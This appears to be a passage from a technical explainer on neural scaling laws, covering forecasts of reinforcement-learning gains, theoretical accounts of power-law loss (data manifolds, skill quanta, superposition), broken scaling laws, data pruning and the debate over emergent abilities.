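A developer who moves to a new kind of data can expect loss to follow a power law with a floor. With less confidence, they can expect the best model size and amount of data to grow at similar rates as compute grows. They have to measure the constants, the exponents and the best ratio of tokens to parameters in new training runs. That ratio was about 20 for text, 200 for *Abra*'s diffusion models and over 400 for raw pixels, partly because tokens hold different amounts of information. At *Abra*'s ratio, a diffusion model with a billion parameters should train on about 195 million pictures of 1,024 tokens each.

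The best shape for the network, meaning the ratio of layer width to number of layers, may also change. Kaplan and colleagues found that shape hardly mattered for text over a wide range. Henighan and colleagues got their best results on pictures and mathematics with a ratio of about five, less than a tenth of the best ratio for text. Training settings partly carry over. In *Scaling Laws for Multimodal Data Mixtures*, models of every size did best, or nearly so, with the learning rate from an existing rule and twice the batch size it recommended.

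## Forecasting reinforcement learning

After pretraining, developers often improve a model's reasoning with reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for successful attempts. The amount of compute used for this stage is growing quickly. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) reports that DeepSeek used about 4% as much computing time on reinforcement learning as on pretraining for its reasoning model R1-Zero, and that OpenAI increased its reinforcement learning compute more than tenfold between its reasoning model o1 and the later o3.

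In a typical run on mathematics, the model writes 16 answers to a problem and a program checks them. If a correct answer gets a reward of 1, a wrong one gets 0, and four of the 16 are correct, the average reward is 0.25. Training then makes each correct answer more probable, in proportion to 1 − 0.25 = 0.75, and each wrong one less probable, in proportion to 0.25. If all 16 are correct or all 16 are wrong, every reward equals the average and the model learns nothing from the problem.

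The quantity to forecast is a success rate, which cannot exceed 100% and may level off well below that. The training data also changes as the model improves, because the model learns from answers it writes itself. Once it has mastered a problem, it learns nothing more from it. Pretraining laws assume a fixed body of text, so developers cannot simply reuse them for reinforcement learning.

### Earlier work on games

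Researchers first ran into these problems in games. For *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, Jones (2021) trained about 200 networks to play Hex, a game in which each player tries to connect two sides of a board. The networks learned by playing against themselves with AlphaZero, which combines a network with a search through possible moves. Jones measured skill in Elo, the chess rating system, in which the difference between two players' ratings gives each player's chance of winning.

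For networks between random and perfect play, ten times the training compute added about 500 Elo, enough to win about 95% of games against the weaker network. Perfect play required about seven times as much compute for each row and column added to the board. Curves fitted to results on small boards also predicted results on larger ones, so a developer could forecast performance on a harder problem from experiments on an easier one, which take less compute.

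Most video games have no opponent to provide a rating, and their scores can rise unevenly. In StarPilot, a shooting game, a player needs some skill at aiming and dodging to score 5 or 10, but not much more to score 15 or 20. Hilton, Tang and Schulman (2023), in *Scaling laws for single-agent reinforcement learning*, replaced each score with the least compute that a model of any size had needed to reach it. They called this intrinsic performance, I, and found that

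I^(−β) = (N_c/N)^(α_N) + (E_c/E)^(α_E),

where N is the number of parameters and E is the number of steps the model has played. The right-hand side has the same form as the one Kaplan and colleagues used for text, with steps in place of tokens.

The best model size grew as a power of compute, with an exponent between 0.4 and 0.8 depending on the game. The amount of training needed varied much more, with a model of a given size having to train about 2,000 times longer on Dota 2, a complex battle game, than on a simple task of naming handwritten digits. Hilton and colleagues suspected that this was partly because delayed rewards make it harder to tell which action earned them. Researchers cannot use intrinsic performance to forecast a score that no model has yet reached, because they don't know how much compute that score takes.

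Zheng, Lyle and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*, avoided this problem by giving models Elo ratings on single-player games. They ran pairs of trained models on the same game levels and counted the higher score on each level as a win. Using runs of up to 10^17 FLOP, they forecast ratings for StarPilot and for Craftax, a game of survival and exploration. At 100 times that compute, both forecasts were about 80 Elo too high, so a model with the forecast rating would have beaten the real one in 61% of games instead of 50%. Forecasts of the raw score were much worse.

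Craftax also showed that changes in a model's behaviour can disturb a scaling law. As compute increased, the larger of two models did better at first, then the smaller, then the larger again. Around the first switch, the models were learning to enter a dungeon and had stopped fighting enemies outside it. Zheng and colleagues think that swapping one skill for another took no extra capacity, so the smaller model did better because it could play more for the same compute. They doubt that a scaling law exists for every game.

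### The S-shaped curve

Khatri and colleagues brought this kind of forecasting to language models with experiments that took more than 400,000 GPU-hours (a GPU-hour is one chip working for an hour). Most of the experiments trained a model with 8 billion parameters on about 53,000 mathematics problems. The researchers kept 1,000 problems out of training and regularly measured the model's success rate on them, with 16 attempts at each. They fitted

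R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B),

where R is the success rate after C GPU-hours and R₀ is the rate at the start. The curve is S-shaped when compute is on a logarithmic axis.

A is the ceiling, the success rate that the run would approach with unlimited compute. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its eventual gain. B sets the steepness of the curve. Going from 10% to 90% of the gain takes 81^(1/B) times the compute, which is about 10 times for B = 1.92 and 13 times for B = 1.70.

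Far beyond the midpoint, the formula becomes approximately

R ≈ A − (A − R₀)·(C_mid/C)^B,

a power law that approaches a ceiling, just as a pretraining loss approaches its floor. But the exponent is much larger than in pretraining. With B = 1.92, doubling the compute removes about three-quarters of the remaining gap, so a run that is well past its midpoint soon has little left to gain.

### When the early leader has the lower ceiling

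Two runs with different batch sizes, here the number of answers used for each parameter update, give a real example of curves that cross. The fitted constants were A = 0.610, B = 1.92 and C_mid = 2,542 for batches of 768 answers, and A = 0.645, B = 1.70 and C_mid = 10,909 for batches of 2,048. The table assumes both runs start with a 30% success rate.

| GPU-hours | Batches of 768 | Batches of 2,048 |
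|---|---|---|
| 2,500 | 45% | 33% |
| 10,000 | 59% | 46% |
| 20,000 | 60% | 55% |
| 50,000 | 61% | 62% |
| 100,000 | 61% | 64% |

At 10,000 GPU-hours, for example, the second formula gives 0.30 + 0.345/(1 + 1.0909^1.70) = 0.46. A developer who compared the two recipes at that point would choose the smaller batch, which is 13 percentage points ahead. The larger batch overtakes it at about 38,000 GPU-hours. (The crossing would come at about 45,000 if both runs started at 20%.)

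The fitted curves can reveal the crossing earlier than the scores do, but only if the estimated ceilings are accurate enough. Khatri and colleagues repeated one recipe three times and estimated the uncertainty in its ceiling at about 2 percentage points. The gap between the two batch sizes is 3.5 points, only modestly larger than that uncertainty, so it is probably real.

### What raised the ceiling

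Three other changes had large effects on the ceiling.

| Recipe | Ceiling | Midpoint (GPU-hours) |
|---|---|---|
| Standard recipe, 8 billion parameters | 61.0% | 2,542 |
| Answers of up to about 32,000 tokens instead of 14,000 | 64.5% | 11,272 |
| Larger model (Llama 4 Scout, 17 billion parameters used per token) | 71.0% | 4,242 |

The third was a more precise calculation of the model's last layer. Some chips generate answers while others update the parameters, and the two groups run different software, so they calculate slightly different probabilities for the same token. The update depends on the ratio of these probabilities, so it is sensitive to small errors. The added precision raised the ceiling from 52% to 61% in an early version of the recipe.

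The formula that turns rewards into updates also mattered. In DAPO, a common version, a token can stop contributing to the update once its probability has moved too far from what it was when the model wrote the answer. CISPO, a newer version, limits the token's weight but keeps the token in the calculation. In the early tests, CISPO had a much higher ceiling than DAPO.

Other choices mostly changed how fast the model improved. They included how to average over tokens, how to rescale the rewards, which problems to drop as they became easy, and whether to penalise long answers. Sending new parameters immediately to the chips that generate answers, instead of between batches, also sped up progress by reducing idle time.

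This division depends on the rest of the recipe. When Khatri and colleagues combined their best choices into a recipe called ScaleRL and then reversed them one at a time, the ceilings all fell within about 2 points of each other. Even the more precise arithmetic and CISPO made little difference to the ceiling of the 8-billion-parameter model, although the arithmetic still helped the larger model. A developer therefore can't assume that a change that raised one recipe's ceiling will raise another's.

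### How far the forecasts reach

The longest run took 100,000 GPU-hours. Khatri and colleagues fitted the curve to the results between 1,500 and 50,000 GPU-hours, and the rest of the run followed it closely. The forecast ceiling was 64.5%, and a fit to the whole run gave 65.5%. For Scout, a curve fitted to the first 16,000 GPU-hours also matched the results up to 45,000.

An ordinary power law with a ceiling did much worse than the S-shaped curve. When fitted to the same part of the longest run, it gave a ceiling of 100%, which fell to 74% without the first 5,000 GPU-hours. The S-shaped curve gave 64.5% in both cases.

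These forecasts extrapolate to only two or three times the compute, while Marin's pretraining forecast covered a factor of 300. They also require the developer to complete a large part of the run first. And the curves only apply if the run stays stable. A recipe based on DeepSeek's broke down after about 6,000 GPU-hours, when too many answers were hitting the length limit.

Shorter runs may not show a ceiling. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared the S-shaped curve with a straight line against the logarithm of compute, which has no ceiling. Both fitted the first 200 updates of two runs almost perfectly. The researchers then continued both runs to 350 updates, nearly doubling the compute. The model trained only on mathematics stayed closer to the straight line, while the one trained on mathematics and code levelled off, as the S-shaped curve had predicted.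 Forecasts were reliable for mathematics tests but less so for coding and planning.

Developers also use reinforcement learning to train agents, which carry out tasks over many steps with software tools. *How Data Scales in Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that predicting the best use of a data budget for agents requires separate counts of tasks, the environments in which the agent works, and recorded attempts, rather than a single measure of data.

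### The effect of the pretrained model

Scout's higher ceiling suggests that the gains depend on the model that pretraining supplies. Tan, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, tested this on Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters. The failure rate on mathematics problems fell as a power law in compute, with the exponent

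k(N) = K_max / (1 + N₀/N).

The exponent is half its maximum for a model with N₀ parameters, two-thirds for one twice as large, and four-fifths for one four times as large. Larger models therefore learned faster, but the benefit of size shrank noticeably beyond 32 billion parameters. A fit to models of up to 32 billion parameters correctly predicted how fast the 72-billion-parameter model would learn. The law has no ceiling below 100% success, so it probably describes only the middle of the S-shaped curve.

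The effects of model size and pretraining data are hard to separate in finished models. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) therefore trained their own models, with 5 million to 1 billion parameters, on chess games and then used reinforcement learning on chess puzzles. Among models given the same reinforcement learning compute, those with a lower pretraining loss solved more puzzles. The rank correlation between loss and success reached −0.99 at high compute. Success also rose faster in models pretrained on more tokens, while the number of parameters mattered less.

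For a model with 20 million parameters, the best share of compute to give to reinforcement learning rather than pretraining rose from 5% at small compute budgets to 32% at large ones. Starting reinforcement learning from a weakly pretrained model wasted compute, but once pretraining was good enough, additional pretraining helped less and less.

Shen and colleagues found the same pattern in a one-billion-parameter language model, which they trained on mathematical text and tested at 14 points between 10 billion and 200 billion tokens. Because loss fell as tokens increased in this single pretraining run, the test can't separate the effect of lower loss from the effect of more tokens.

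The kind of pretraining text also matters. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) found that adding 10 billion tokens of mathematics-heavy text to the pretraining of a billion-parameter model greatly increased its later gain from reinforcement learning. Using a 4-billion-parameter model instead improved the starting score but hardly changed the gain. This seems to conflict with the Qwen2.5 results, though part of the difference may come from how the gain is measured. A larger model that starts with fewer failures can remove a larger share of them without gaining more percentage points.

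### Thinking time and repeated attempts

A trained model can also do better if it uses more compute on each answer. Jones measured this effect in the board game Hex by varying how many positions the program searched before each move. With ten times the training compute, the program could play at the same level with about one-fifteenth of the search. Language models also use more compute per answer when they write out longer reasoning first. Two forecasts are therefore comparable only if they assume the same compute per answer.

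They also need to allow the same number of attempts. In Cheng and colleagues' experiments, reinforcement learning often raised the success rate on a single attempt but lowered the share of problems that the model solved at least once in 1,024 attempts. Both measures can rise when success is rare. On a planning puzzle called BoxNet, one model's single-attempt rate rose from 3.8% to 9.9%, and the share it solved within 1,024 attempts rose from 34% to 51%.

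## Why loss follows a power law, and when it stops

Every forecast described so far assumes that a curve keeps its shape beyond the runs used to fit it. When Kaplan and colleagues published the first scaling laws for language models, they had no solid theory to support this assumption. Researchers have since proposed several explanations, each of which predicts an exponent that experiments can test. Each also gives a different reason why loss would depart from a power law.

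### Dividing up the data

A colour picture of 32 × 32 pixels is a list of 3,072 numbers, but almost all such lists look like static. Real pictures differ in far fewer ways, such as the position of an object or the direction of the light. If d numbers can describe the differences that matter, the data lies on a manifold with an intrinsic dimension of d.

Sharma and Kaplan (2020), in *A Neural Scaling Law from the Dimension of the Data Manifold*, proposed that a network uses its parameters to divide this manifold into small regions and makes a simple prediction in each. Suppose that the regions are cubes with sides of length s and that their number is proportional to N, the number of parameters. Filling a d-dimensional space takes s^(−d) cubes, so s shrinks as N^(−1/d). If the prediction inside each cube is a straight-line approximation, its error is proportional to s^2 and its squared error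 to s^4. That gives

reducible loss ∝ N^(−4/d).

Cross-entropy follows the same rule once the predictions are nearly right. The exponent is 0.5 for 8 dimensions and 0.08 for 50.

The theory also explains why the power-law lines are so long. Halving the side of each cube takes 2^d times as many parameters, or about 10^15 times as many in 50 dimensions. A model could therefore grow enormously while the cubes became only slightly smaller, so there would be little reason for its behaviour to change.

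To test this, Sharma and Kaplan built random "teacher" networks with 2 to 19 inputs and trained "student" networks of many sizes to copy them. They estimated d separately, using the distances between neighbouring points in the students' last hidden layer, and it was close to 4 divided by the exponent. They also added the outputs of two teachers, one with three inputs and one with six. The exponent matched the one for the six-input teacher alone, as the theory predicts for a task that splits into independent parts.

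The theory did less well on language. Kaplan and colleagues had measured an exponent of 0.076, which implies 53 dimensions, but the estimate from the smallest GPT-2 was at least 90. This doesn't contradict Sharma and Kaplan, who treat 4/d as a lower limit on the exponent because simple structure in the data can make loss fall faster. Still, such a loose limit is little help in forecasting. The theory describes only the loss above the floor, and a later fit that included a floor, by Besiroglu and colleagues, widened the gap. Its exponent of 0.35 would imply about 11 dimensions.

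*Explaining Neural Scaling Laws* (Bahri, Dyer and colleagues, 2021) extended the argument to the amount of data. When a large model has few training examples, its error on a new example depends on the distance to the nearest training example, which shrinks as D^(−1/d). The exponents for data and parameters should then both be inversely proportional to d.

"Explaining Neural Scaling Laws" also identified a kind of scaling in which the exponent is 1 whatever the data. It appears when a small model has far more examples than parameters, or when a network is extremely wide for its dataset. The remaining improvement then comes from averaging out random variation. Experiments on several image collections and network designs agreed well with the exponent of 1. For the other kind of scaling, the link between the exponent and the data's dimension was clear for artificial data but not for real photographs.

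Another of their experiments suggests that the exponent depends more on the inputs than on the task. Merging the 100 categories of an image dataset into a few broad ones left the exponent for data unchanged, while adding noise to the images changed it considerably.

### Learning skills in order of frequency

*The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu and colleagues, 2023) bases its explanation on skills instead of geometry. It assumes that predicting text requires many separate pieces of knowledge, called quanta. In this account, a model either has a quantum or lacks it, and learns the most frequently useful ones first.

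Suppose that skill number k helps with a share of tokens proportional to k^(−(α+1)), and that learning it lowers the loss on those tokens by a fixed amount. A model with the first n skills still has the extra loss from all the others, which is proportional to

(n+1)^(−(α+1)) + (n+2)^(−(α+1)) + … ≈ n^(−α)/α.

With α = 1, for example, the sum is 0.095 after 10 skills and 0.010 after 100. If every skill takes up the same number of parameters, n is proportional to N, so the power law in the frequencies makes the reducible loss fall as N^(−α).

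Michaud and colleagues assume that a model needs a certain number of examples to learn each skill, so learning rarer skills takes a larger dataset. The number of skills learned, n, therefore grows only as D^(1/(α+1)), and the exponent for data is α/(α+1). This is always smaller than α, the exponent for parameters.

The researchers built an artificial task that fits the theory's assumptions. It had 500 subtasks whose frequencies followed a power law, and in each one the network had to determine whether the sum of three particular bits was odd or even. The network learned each subtask abruptly, but the average loss fell smoothly along a power law. The theory predicted the exponents only roughly. For training steps, it predicted 0.29, and the measured value was 0.45.

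The idea is harder to test on real text because nobody has a list of the skills needed to predict it. Michaud and colleagues took 10,000 tokens that a small language model predicted well and grouped those that would change its parameters in similar ways during training. In one group, each token was the next number in a sequence. The sizes of the groups fell with a slope of −1.24, while the model family's loss curve implied −1.08. The researchers put the uncertainty at 0.2 or more, so the two slopes agree, but the test is weak. The loss curve had no floor, and an exponent of 0.35 would have implied a slope of −1.35, which also agrees with the measured one.

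The relationship between the two exponents gives a sharper test. The skills account predicts a data exponent of 0.25 when the parameter exponent is 0.34, while the manifold account predicts equal exponents. The Chinchilla paper reported 0.34 for parameters and 0.28 for data, which Michaud and colleagues noted was slightly closer to their skills account than to equal exponents. Besiroglu and colleagues' corrected fit reverses the result. It gives 0.35 for parameters and 0.37 for data, where the skills account predicts 0.26, so equal exponents fit much better.

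The assumption that skills are all-or-nothing is also doubtful. Loss on most individual tokens improved at several model sizes, which could mean that many skills contribute to each token or that learning is gradual. The account also assumes the power law in frequencies without explaining it. *The semantic landscape paradigm for neural networks* (2023) tries to derive a power law instead by assuming that a network must cross barriers to learn and that high barriers are exponentially rarer than low ones.

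### Storing more features than dimensions

A language model represents each feature, such as a token or concept, as a direction in a space whose number of dimensions equals the model's width. A model of width m has room for only m directions at right angles to each other. The width is usually a few thousand, but the vocabulary alone may have more than 50,000 tokens. The model can represent more than m features if their directions overlap, which researchers call superposition, but each feature then interferes slightly with the others.

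Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, studied this in a small network that compresses a list of features and tries to recover it, varying how much the features overlapped. With little overlap, the network kept the most common features and dropped the rest, and the loss was the total frequency of the dropped features. This is the same sum as in the skills account, and it gives a power law only if the frequencies follow one.

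With strong overlap, the network stored every feature, and the loss came from interference between them. If many directions are spread evenly through m dimensions, the typical squared overlap between two of them is about 1/m, so doubling the width halves this part of the loss. The exponent relating loss to width stayed near 1 for several very different frequency distributions. It rose only when frequencies fell faster than about k^(−1.5). Token frequencies in real text fall more slowly than that, roughly as 1/k.

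Liu and colleagues then examined four families of public language models with about 100 million to 70 billion parameters. The squared overlaps in the output layer fell roughly as 1/m, and the loss fell as a power of width, with an exponent of 0.91 ± 0.04. This evidence from real language models is stronger than that for the manifold or skills account, because Liu and colleagues checked the proposed mechanism as well as the loss curve. But the wider models are also deeper, so the exponent may include some of the benefit of depth.

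### Width, depth and training time

Liu, in *Neural Scaling Laws Trilogy*, deals with depth separately and combines three studies in one formula:

L = E + a/m + b/ℓ + c/τ^(1/3),

where ℓ is the number of layers and τ is training time, measured by adding up the learning rates of all the updates. The width term comes from superposition. The depth term comes from averaging, because most layers make similar small corrections and their individual errors partly cancel. The time term comes from the output layer. The correct next token is often nearly certain, and to give it a probability close to 1 the model must produce very large internal scores. The closer it gets, the smaller the corrections become, so progress slows along a power law.

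A model of width m and depth ℓ has roughly 12m²ℓ parameters. If width and depth grow together, N grows as m³, and the width and depth terms both fall as N^(−1/3). In a single pass through the data, τ is roughly proportional to the number of tokens, so the last term falls as D^(−1/3). With the best split between parameters and tokens, reducible loss falls as C^(−1/6), an exponent of 0.167. The original Chinchilla fit gives 0.155, and the corrected fit gives 0.178.

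Liu fitted the formula, with the exponents left free, to about 200 of the Chinchilla runs that Besiroglu and colleagues had recovered. The fitted exponents were 0.98 ± 0.08 for width, 1.2 ± 0.3 for depth and 0.30 ± 0.01 for data. The width result is good evidence for the theory. The depth result is weaker evidence, because the theory allowed an exponent of either 1 or 3 and the fit was needed to choose between them. The data exponent is about three standard errors below the predicted 1/3, which Liu attributes to differences in learning rates between runs.

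New experiments support the depth term in a simplified setting. Peng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Inverse-Depth Scaling From Nonlinearity In Attention*, trained small transformers to find the two examples most like a new one and average their labels. Attention is the part of a transformer that decides how much weight to give each earlier token. With a linear version of attention, the loss stopped improving after one or two layers. With the usual nonlinear version, which can concentrate on a few relevant tokens, it followed

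shared error + (individual error)/ℓ

for every data distribution they tried. The formula for an ensemble of separate models has the same form. In fact, the main experiment made the network equivalent to an ensemble, since every layer read the same unchanged inputs and the output averaged their predictions, so some of the result was built in. Peng and colleagues saw similar signs when they relaxed this design. They also found that extra depth could not remove the shared error.

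### Where the explanations compete

| Explanation | Quantity increased | Predicted exponent | What sets it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data manifold | Parameters or data | about 4/d | Dimension of the data |
| Separate skills | Parameters | α | Frequencies of the skills |
| Separate skills | Data | α/(α+1) | Frequencies of the skills |
| Superposition | Width | 1 | Geometry |
| Averaging over layers | Depth | 1 | Network design |
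| Slowing corrections | Training time | 1/3 | Output layer and loss |

The manifold and skills accounts are more closely related than they appear. Bahri and colleagues showed that a linear model learns a list of patterns of decreasing strength, and that its loss is a sum over the patterns it hasn't learned. If the data lies on a smooth manifold, the strengths typically follow a power law whose exponent is set by the manifold's dimension. The manifold's geometry could therefore produce the list of patterns.

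The main dispute is whether the data determines the exponent at all. Liu accepts that it does for linear models trained on squared error, but argues that in language models the network's design matters more. Aghajanyan and colleagues fitted parameter exponents from 0.12 for captioned pictures to 0.37 for code, which is evidence against a universal value. The dispute may partly be about where the claims apply, because the time term depends on the assumption that the next token is nearly certain, which is often true of text and probably much less true of the tokens that encode pictures.

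The accounts also differ on what "more data" does. In Liu's formula, the benefit comes from extra updates, so a developer with enough good and varied text could keep improving a model by training for longer. But training on a fixed dataset can't improve a model indefinitely, because repeated tokens lose value. In Chai and Xiong's experiments, they were worth on average half as much as fresh ones after four to ten passes, depending on the run. In Muennighoff and colleagues' formula, that takes about 25 passes.

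Different explanations could be right for different terms. Liu and colleagues suggested in 2025 that width might limit how well a model stores features while depth limits how well it combines them, and that the depth term might behave like manifold fitting. The later fit was more consistent with averaging, but its margin of error on depth is too wide to settle the question.

### Lines with a break

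The most familiar reason for the line to bend is a floor on the loss, but the theories suggest others. Sharma and Kaplan consider a hypothetical manifold shaped like a pancake, whose thickness adds a dimension only for models large enough to resolve it. Above that size, the loss falls more slowly. In the skills account, the line bends if the frequencies of the rarest skills don't follow the same power law as those of the common ones. The superposition account predicts that the loss falls faster once a model is wide enough to give every feature its own direction.

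Ethan Caballero and colleagues had earlier proposed a formula for such curves, the broken neural scaling law. With one break, and leaving out the floor, it can be written as

y = k·x^(−b)·(1 + (x/x₁)^(1/f))^(−c·f).

Well below x₁, the bracket is close to 1, and the curve is a power law with exponent b. Well above x₁, the exponent is b + c. The constant f sets how gradual the change is, and a small f means a sharp corner. The broken law can get steeper or flatter at the bend, while a sum of falling power laws, such as the Chinchilla formula, can only get flatter.

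In *Unified Neural Scaling Laws*, Caballero, Jaini and colleagues (2026) extended this to several quantities at once, including parameters, dataset size, training steps and learning rate. Their formula has extra terms for overfitting and badly chosen settings, so the predicted loss can rise as well as fall. They fitted it to smaller runs and tested it on larger ones. On the Chinchilla runs, the typical error was 0.4%, compared with 1.7% for the Chinchilla formula. On Muennighoff and colleagues' runs with repeated text, it was 0.8%, compared with 6.2% for those researchers' own formula. The new formula gave the best forecast in 8 of 9 language tests and 14 of 23 image tests.

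A formula with enough breaks can match almost any smooth curve, so a close fit to existing runs doesn't show that the formula is right. Its forecasts are better evidence, although most extend only a little beyond the runs used to fit it. Caballero and colleagues choose the number of breaks by holding back some of the larger runs and testing the fits against them. This method can't detect a break that lies beyond the largest run.

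### Choosing better data

A developer can also change the exponent for data by changing the data. *Beyond Neural Scaling Laws* (Sorscher, Geirhos and colleagues, 2022) argued that error falls slowly with dataset size because most new examples repeat what a model already knows. In a simple mathematical model, it showed that discarding the least useful examples could make error fall exponentially with the number kept. The developer should keep the hardest examples when data is plentiful and the easiest when it is scarce.

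They then trained image classifiers on selected parts of standard collections, including ImageNet, and error fell faster than a power law over the range they tested. Finding the useful examples was difficult. Most of the ten selection methods they compared worked poorly on ImageNet, and the best needed a label for every picture and a lot of computation. They also developed a method that needed less computation and no labels. It grouped similar pictures, treated those far from the centre of their group as hard, and did about as well as the best method.

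The faster fall in loss is measured against only the examples kept. To keep loss falling at that rate, a developer has to discard a growing share of an ever larger pool of examples, so selection reduces training compute more than it reduces data collection.

The skills account helps explain why data selection works. Without selection, a developer has to collect a great deal of text to get enough examples of a rare skill. A perfect selector would supply just enough examples of each skill, so the number of skills learned would grow in proportion to D and the exponent would rise from α/(α+1) to α, or from 0.26 to 0.35 when α = 0.35. Loss would still follow a power law, so the exponential improvement in Sorscher and colleagues' mathematical model depends on more than evening out the frequencies of skills.

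### Seeing a break in advance

Whether small runs can reveal a coming break depends mostly on how gradual the break is. The table shows how far the curve falls below the original straight line when the exponent in the broken law rises from 0.1 to 0.3.

| Scale, compared with the break | Gradual break (f = 1) | Sharp break (f = 0.25) |
|---|---|---|
| One hundredth | 0.2% | less than 0.001% |
| One tenth | 1.9% | less than 0.001% |
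| At the break | 13% | 3.4% |
| Ten times | 38% | 37% |

Chance differences between Kaplan and colleagues' runs were about 0.02 in loss, or roughly 1% of a loss of 2. A careful developer might therefore notice the gradual break with runs a tenth of the size at which it occurs, but not with runs a hundredth of that size. The sharp break would be invisible until the runs had almost reached it. If the largest small run were a hundredth of the size at which the gradual break occurs, and the planned run were 300 times larger than that small run, the straight-line forecast would be off by 24%.

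Averaging many runs makes faint signs easier to see. Caballero and colleagues tested their formula on a puzzle in which a network must find which 4 of 40 bits determine the answer. The network's loss shows no visible progress for hundreds of updates and then drops. The formula forecast the drop correctly, but every measurement was an average over more than 100 runs, which no developer could afford for a large language model. Even when they simulated results with no noise, the formula could forecast past a break only if some of the fitted points were close enough to it. The same limit applies to abrupt gains on individual tasks.

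Measurements inside the network may give a clearer signal than the loss, which combines several terms with an unknown floor. If superposition explains the width term, the overlaps between stored features should keep falling as 1/m for as long as that term does. Liu reports no sign of levelling off in the models examined so far, which is a reason to expect further gains from width. The result doesn't show when depth, training time or the supply of good text will become the limit.

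## Predicting abilities from loss

A developer who knows the loss a planned model will reach still doesn't know which exam questions it will answer or which programs it will write. The loss is an average over all kinds of text, and a test may depend on a tiny share of that text. If predicting one token in 10,000 requires a certain calculation, and learning it lowers the loss on those tokens by 2, the average loss falls by 0.0002. That is a hundredth of the difference due to chance between two of Kaplan and colleagues' training runs.

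### Ten steps in a row

The way a test is scored can also hide steady progress. Suppose a task has ten steps and one mistake ruins the result. If a model gets each step right with probability p, independently of the others, it completes the task with probability p^10.

| Accuracy on one step | Loss per step | Average number of wrong steps | Success on the whole task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.69 | 5 | 0.1% |
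| 60% | 0.51 | 4 | 0.6% |
| 70% | 0.36 | 3 | 3% |
| 80% | 0.22 | 2 | 11% |
| 90% | 0.11 | 1 | 35% |
| 95% | 0.05 | 0.5 | 60% |
| 99% | 0.01 | 0.1 | 90% |

If a task requires ten correct steps, raising a model's accuracy on each step from 50% to 70% adds less than 3 percentage points to its final score, while raising it from 70% to 95% adds 57. On a test with 100 such tasks, a model with 50% accuracy per step has a 91% chance of scoring zero, so it would probably look as if it couldn't do them at all.

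Multiple-choice tests have a different problem, because the score also depends on the probabilities the model gives to the wrong answers. If its probability for the right answer rises from 10% to 20%, its loss on that answer falls from 2.30 to 1.61. But if its probability for one of the wrong answers rises from 5% to 30% at the same time, the model switches from the right answer to the wrong one. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) points out that an accurate forecast therefore has to track the probabilities of both right and wrong answers.

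### The dispute over emergent abilities

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) defines an ability as emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones don't. Extrapolating from the smaller models' scores would not predict such an ability. The paper gives dozens of examples.

| Ability | Model | Parameters | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three-digit addition and subtraction | GPT-3 | 13 billion | 2.3 × 10^22 |
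| Doing better on word problems by writing out the steps | LaMDA | 68 billion | 1.3 × 10^23 |
| Four- and five-digit addition and subtraction | GPT-3 | 175 billion | 3.1 × 10^23 |
| Truthful answers to misleading questions (TruthfulQA) | Gopher | 280 billion | 5.0 × 10^23 |
| Telling whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences (WiC) | PaLM | 540 billion | 2.5 × 10^24 |

Wei and colleagues noted that better training text can lower the thresholds at which abilities appear.

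They also considered whether the scoring caused the jumps. On six of the tasks, the loss on the correct answers improved even among small models whose scores were flat. But they thought the scoring was at best part of the explanation, because scores also jumped on classification tasks, where the model doesn't have to produce a long answer without a mistake.

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that the scoring creates the jumps. They assumed that the loss per token falls smoothly, as (c/N)^α for a model with N parameters. The probability of getting one token right is then exp(−(c/N)^α), and the probability of getting all T tokens of an answer right is

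exp(−T·(c/N)^α).

For large T, this stays near zero over a wide range of model sizes and then climbs steeply. The average number of wrong tokens changes smoothly over the same range.

"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" tested four models from the GPT-3 family on two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. The ability seemed to appear suddenly when only perfect answers counted, but counting the wrong digits in the same answers showed that the models improved smoothly with size. Using more test problems also showed that the smaller models got some answers exactly right, more often than chance.

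Schaeffer and colleagues then looked at the BIG-bench tasks, which supplied many of the examples of emergent abilities. Two ways of scoring, exact match and multiple choice, accounted for more than 92% of those that earlier researchers had labelled emergent. LaMDA's jumps on multiple-choice tasks disappeared under the Brier score, which adds up the squared errors in the probabilities that a model gives to the options. The team also produced "emergent" abilities in image networks by choosing harsh scoring rules.

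The arithmetic results are convincing, but the Brier score is weaker evidence because it also improves when a model becomes less overconfident. For example, a model with chance accuracy on a four-option test might always give one option 70% and the others 10% each. Its average Brier score would be 1.02 (lower is better). If it gave every option 25% instead, its score would improve to 0.75, even though it would be no better at identifying the right answer.

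In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) found a loss threshold that remained when they changed the scoring method. They trained models with 1.5 billion, 6 billion and 32 billion parameters on up to 3 trillion tokens of English and Chinese, and tested them on 12 tasks about every 43 billion tokens. On eight tasks, scores rose steadily as the loss fell. On the other four (two sets of exam questions and two of mathematical word problems), all three models did no better than chance until their loss fell to about 2.2.

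For the exam questions, Du and colleagues also measured the probability the models gave to the right answer. It stayed at chance level until the same threshold and then climbed gradually. The Brier score started to improve before the threshold, but they warned that a better Brier score does not always mean a model is getting better at the task. Scores rose steadily on a reading test with nearly the same multiple-choice format, so the format can't fully explain the threshold either. Du and colleagues suspected that the exam questions were harder.

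Chance in training can also produce jumps. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) examined models trained to add numbers, using the highest loss on any token of the answer as a continuous measure. The results of different runs still formed two groups, so all-or-nothing scoring could not fully explain the split. When runs divide like this, a developer who trains only one model of each size may see a jump that is partly due to luck.

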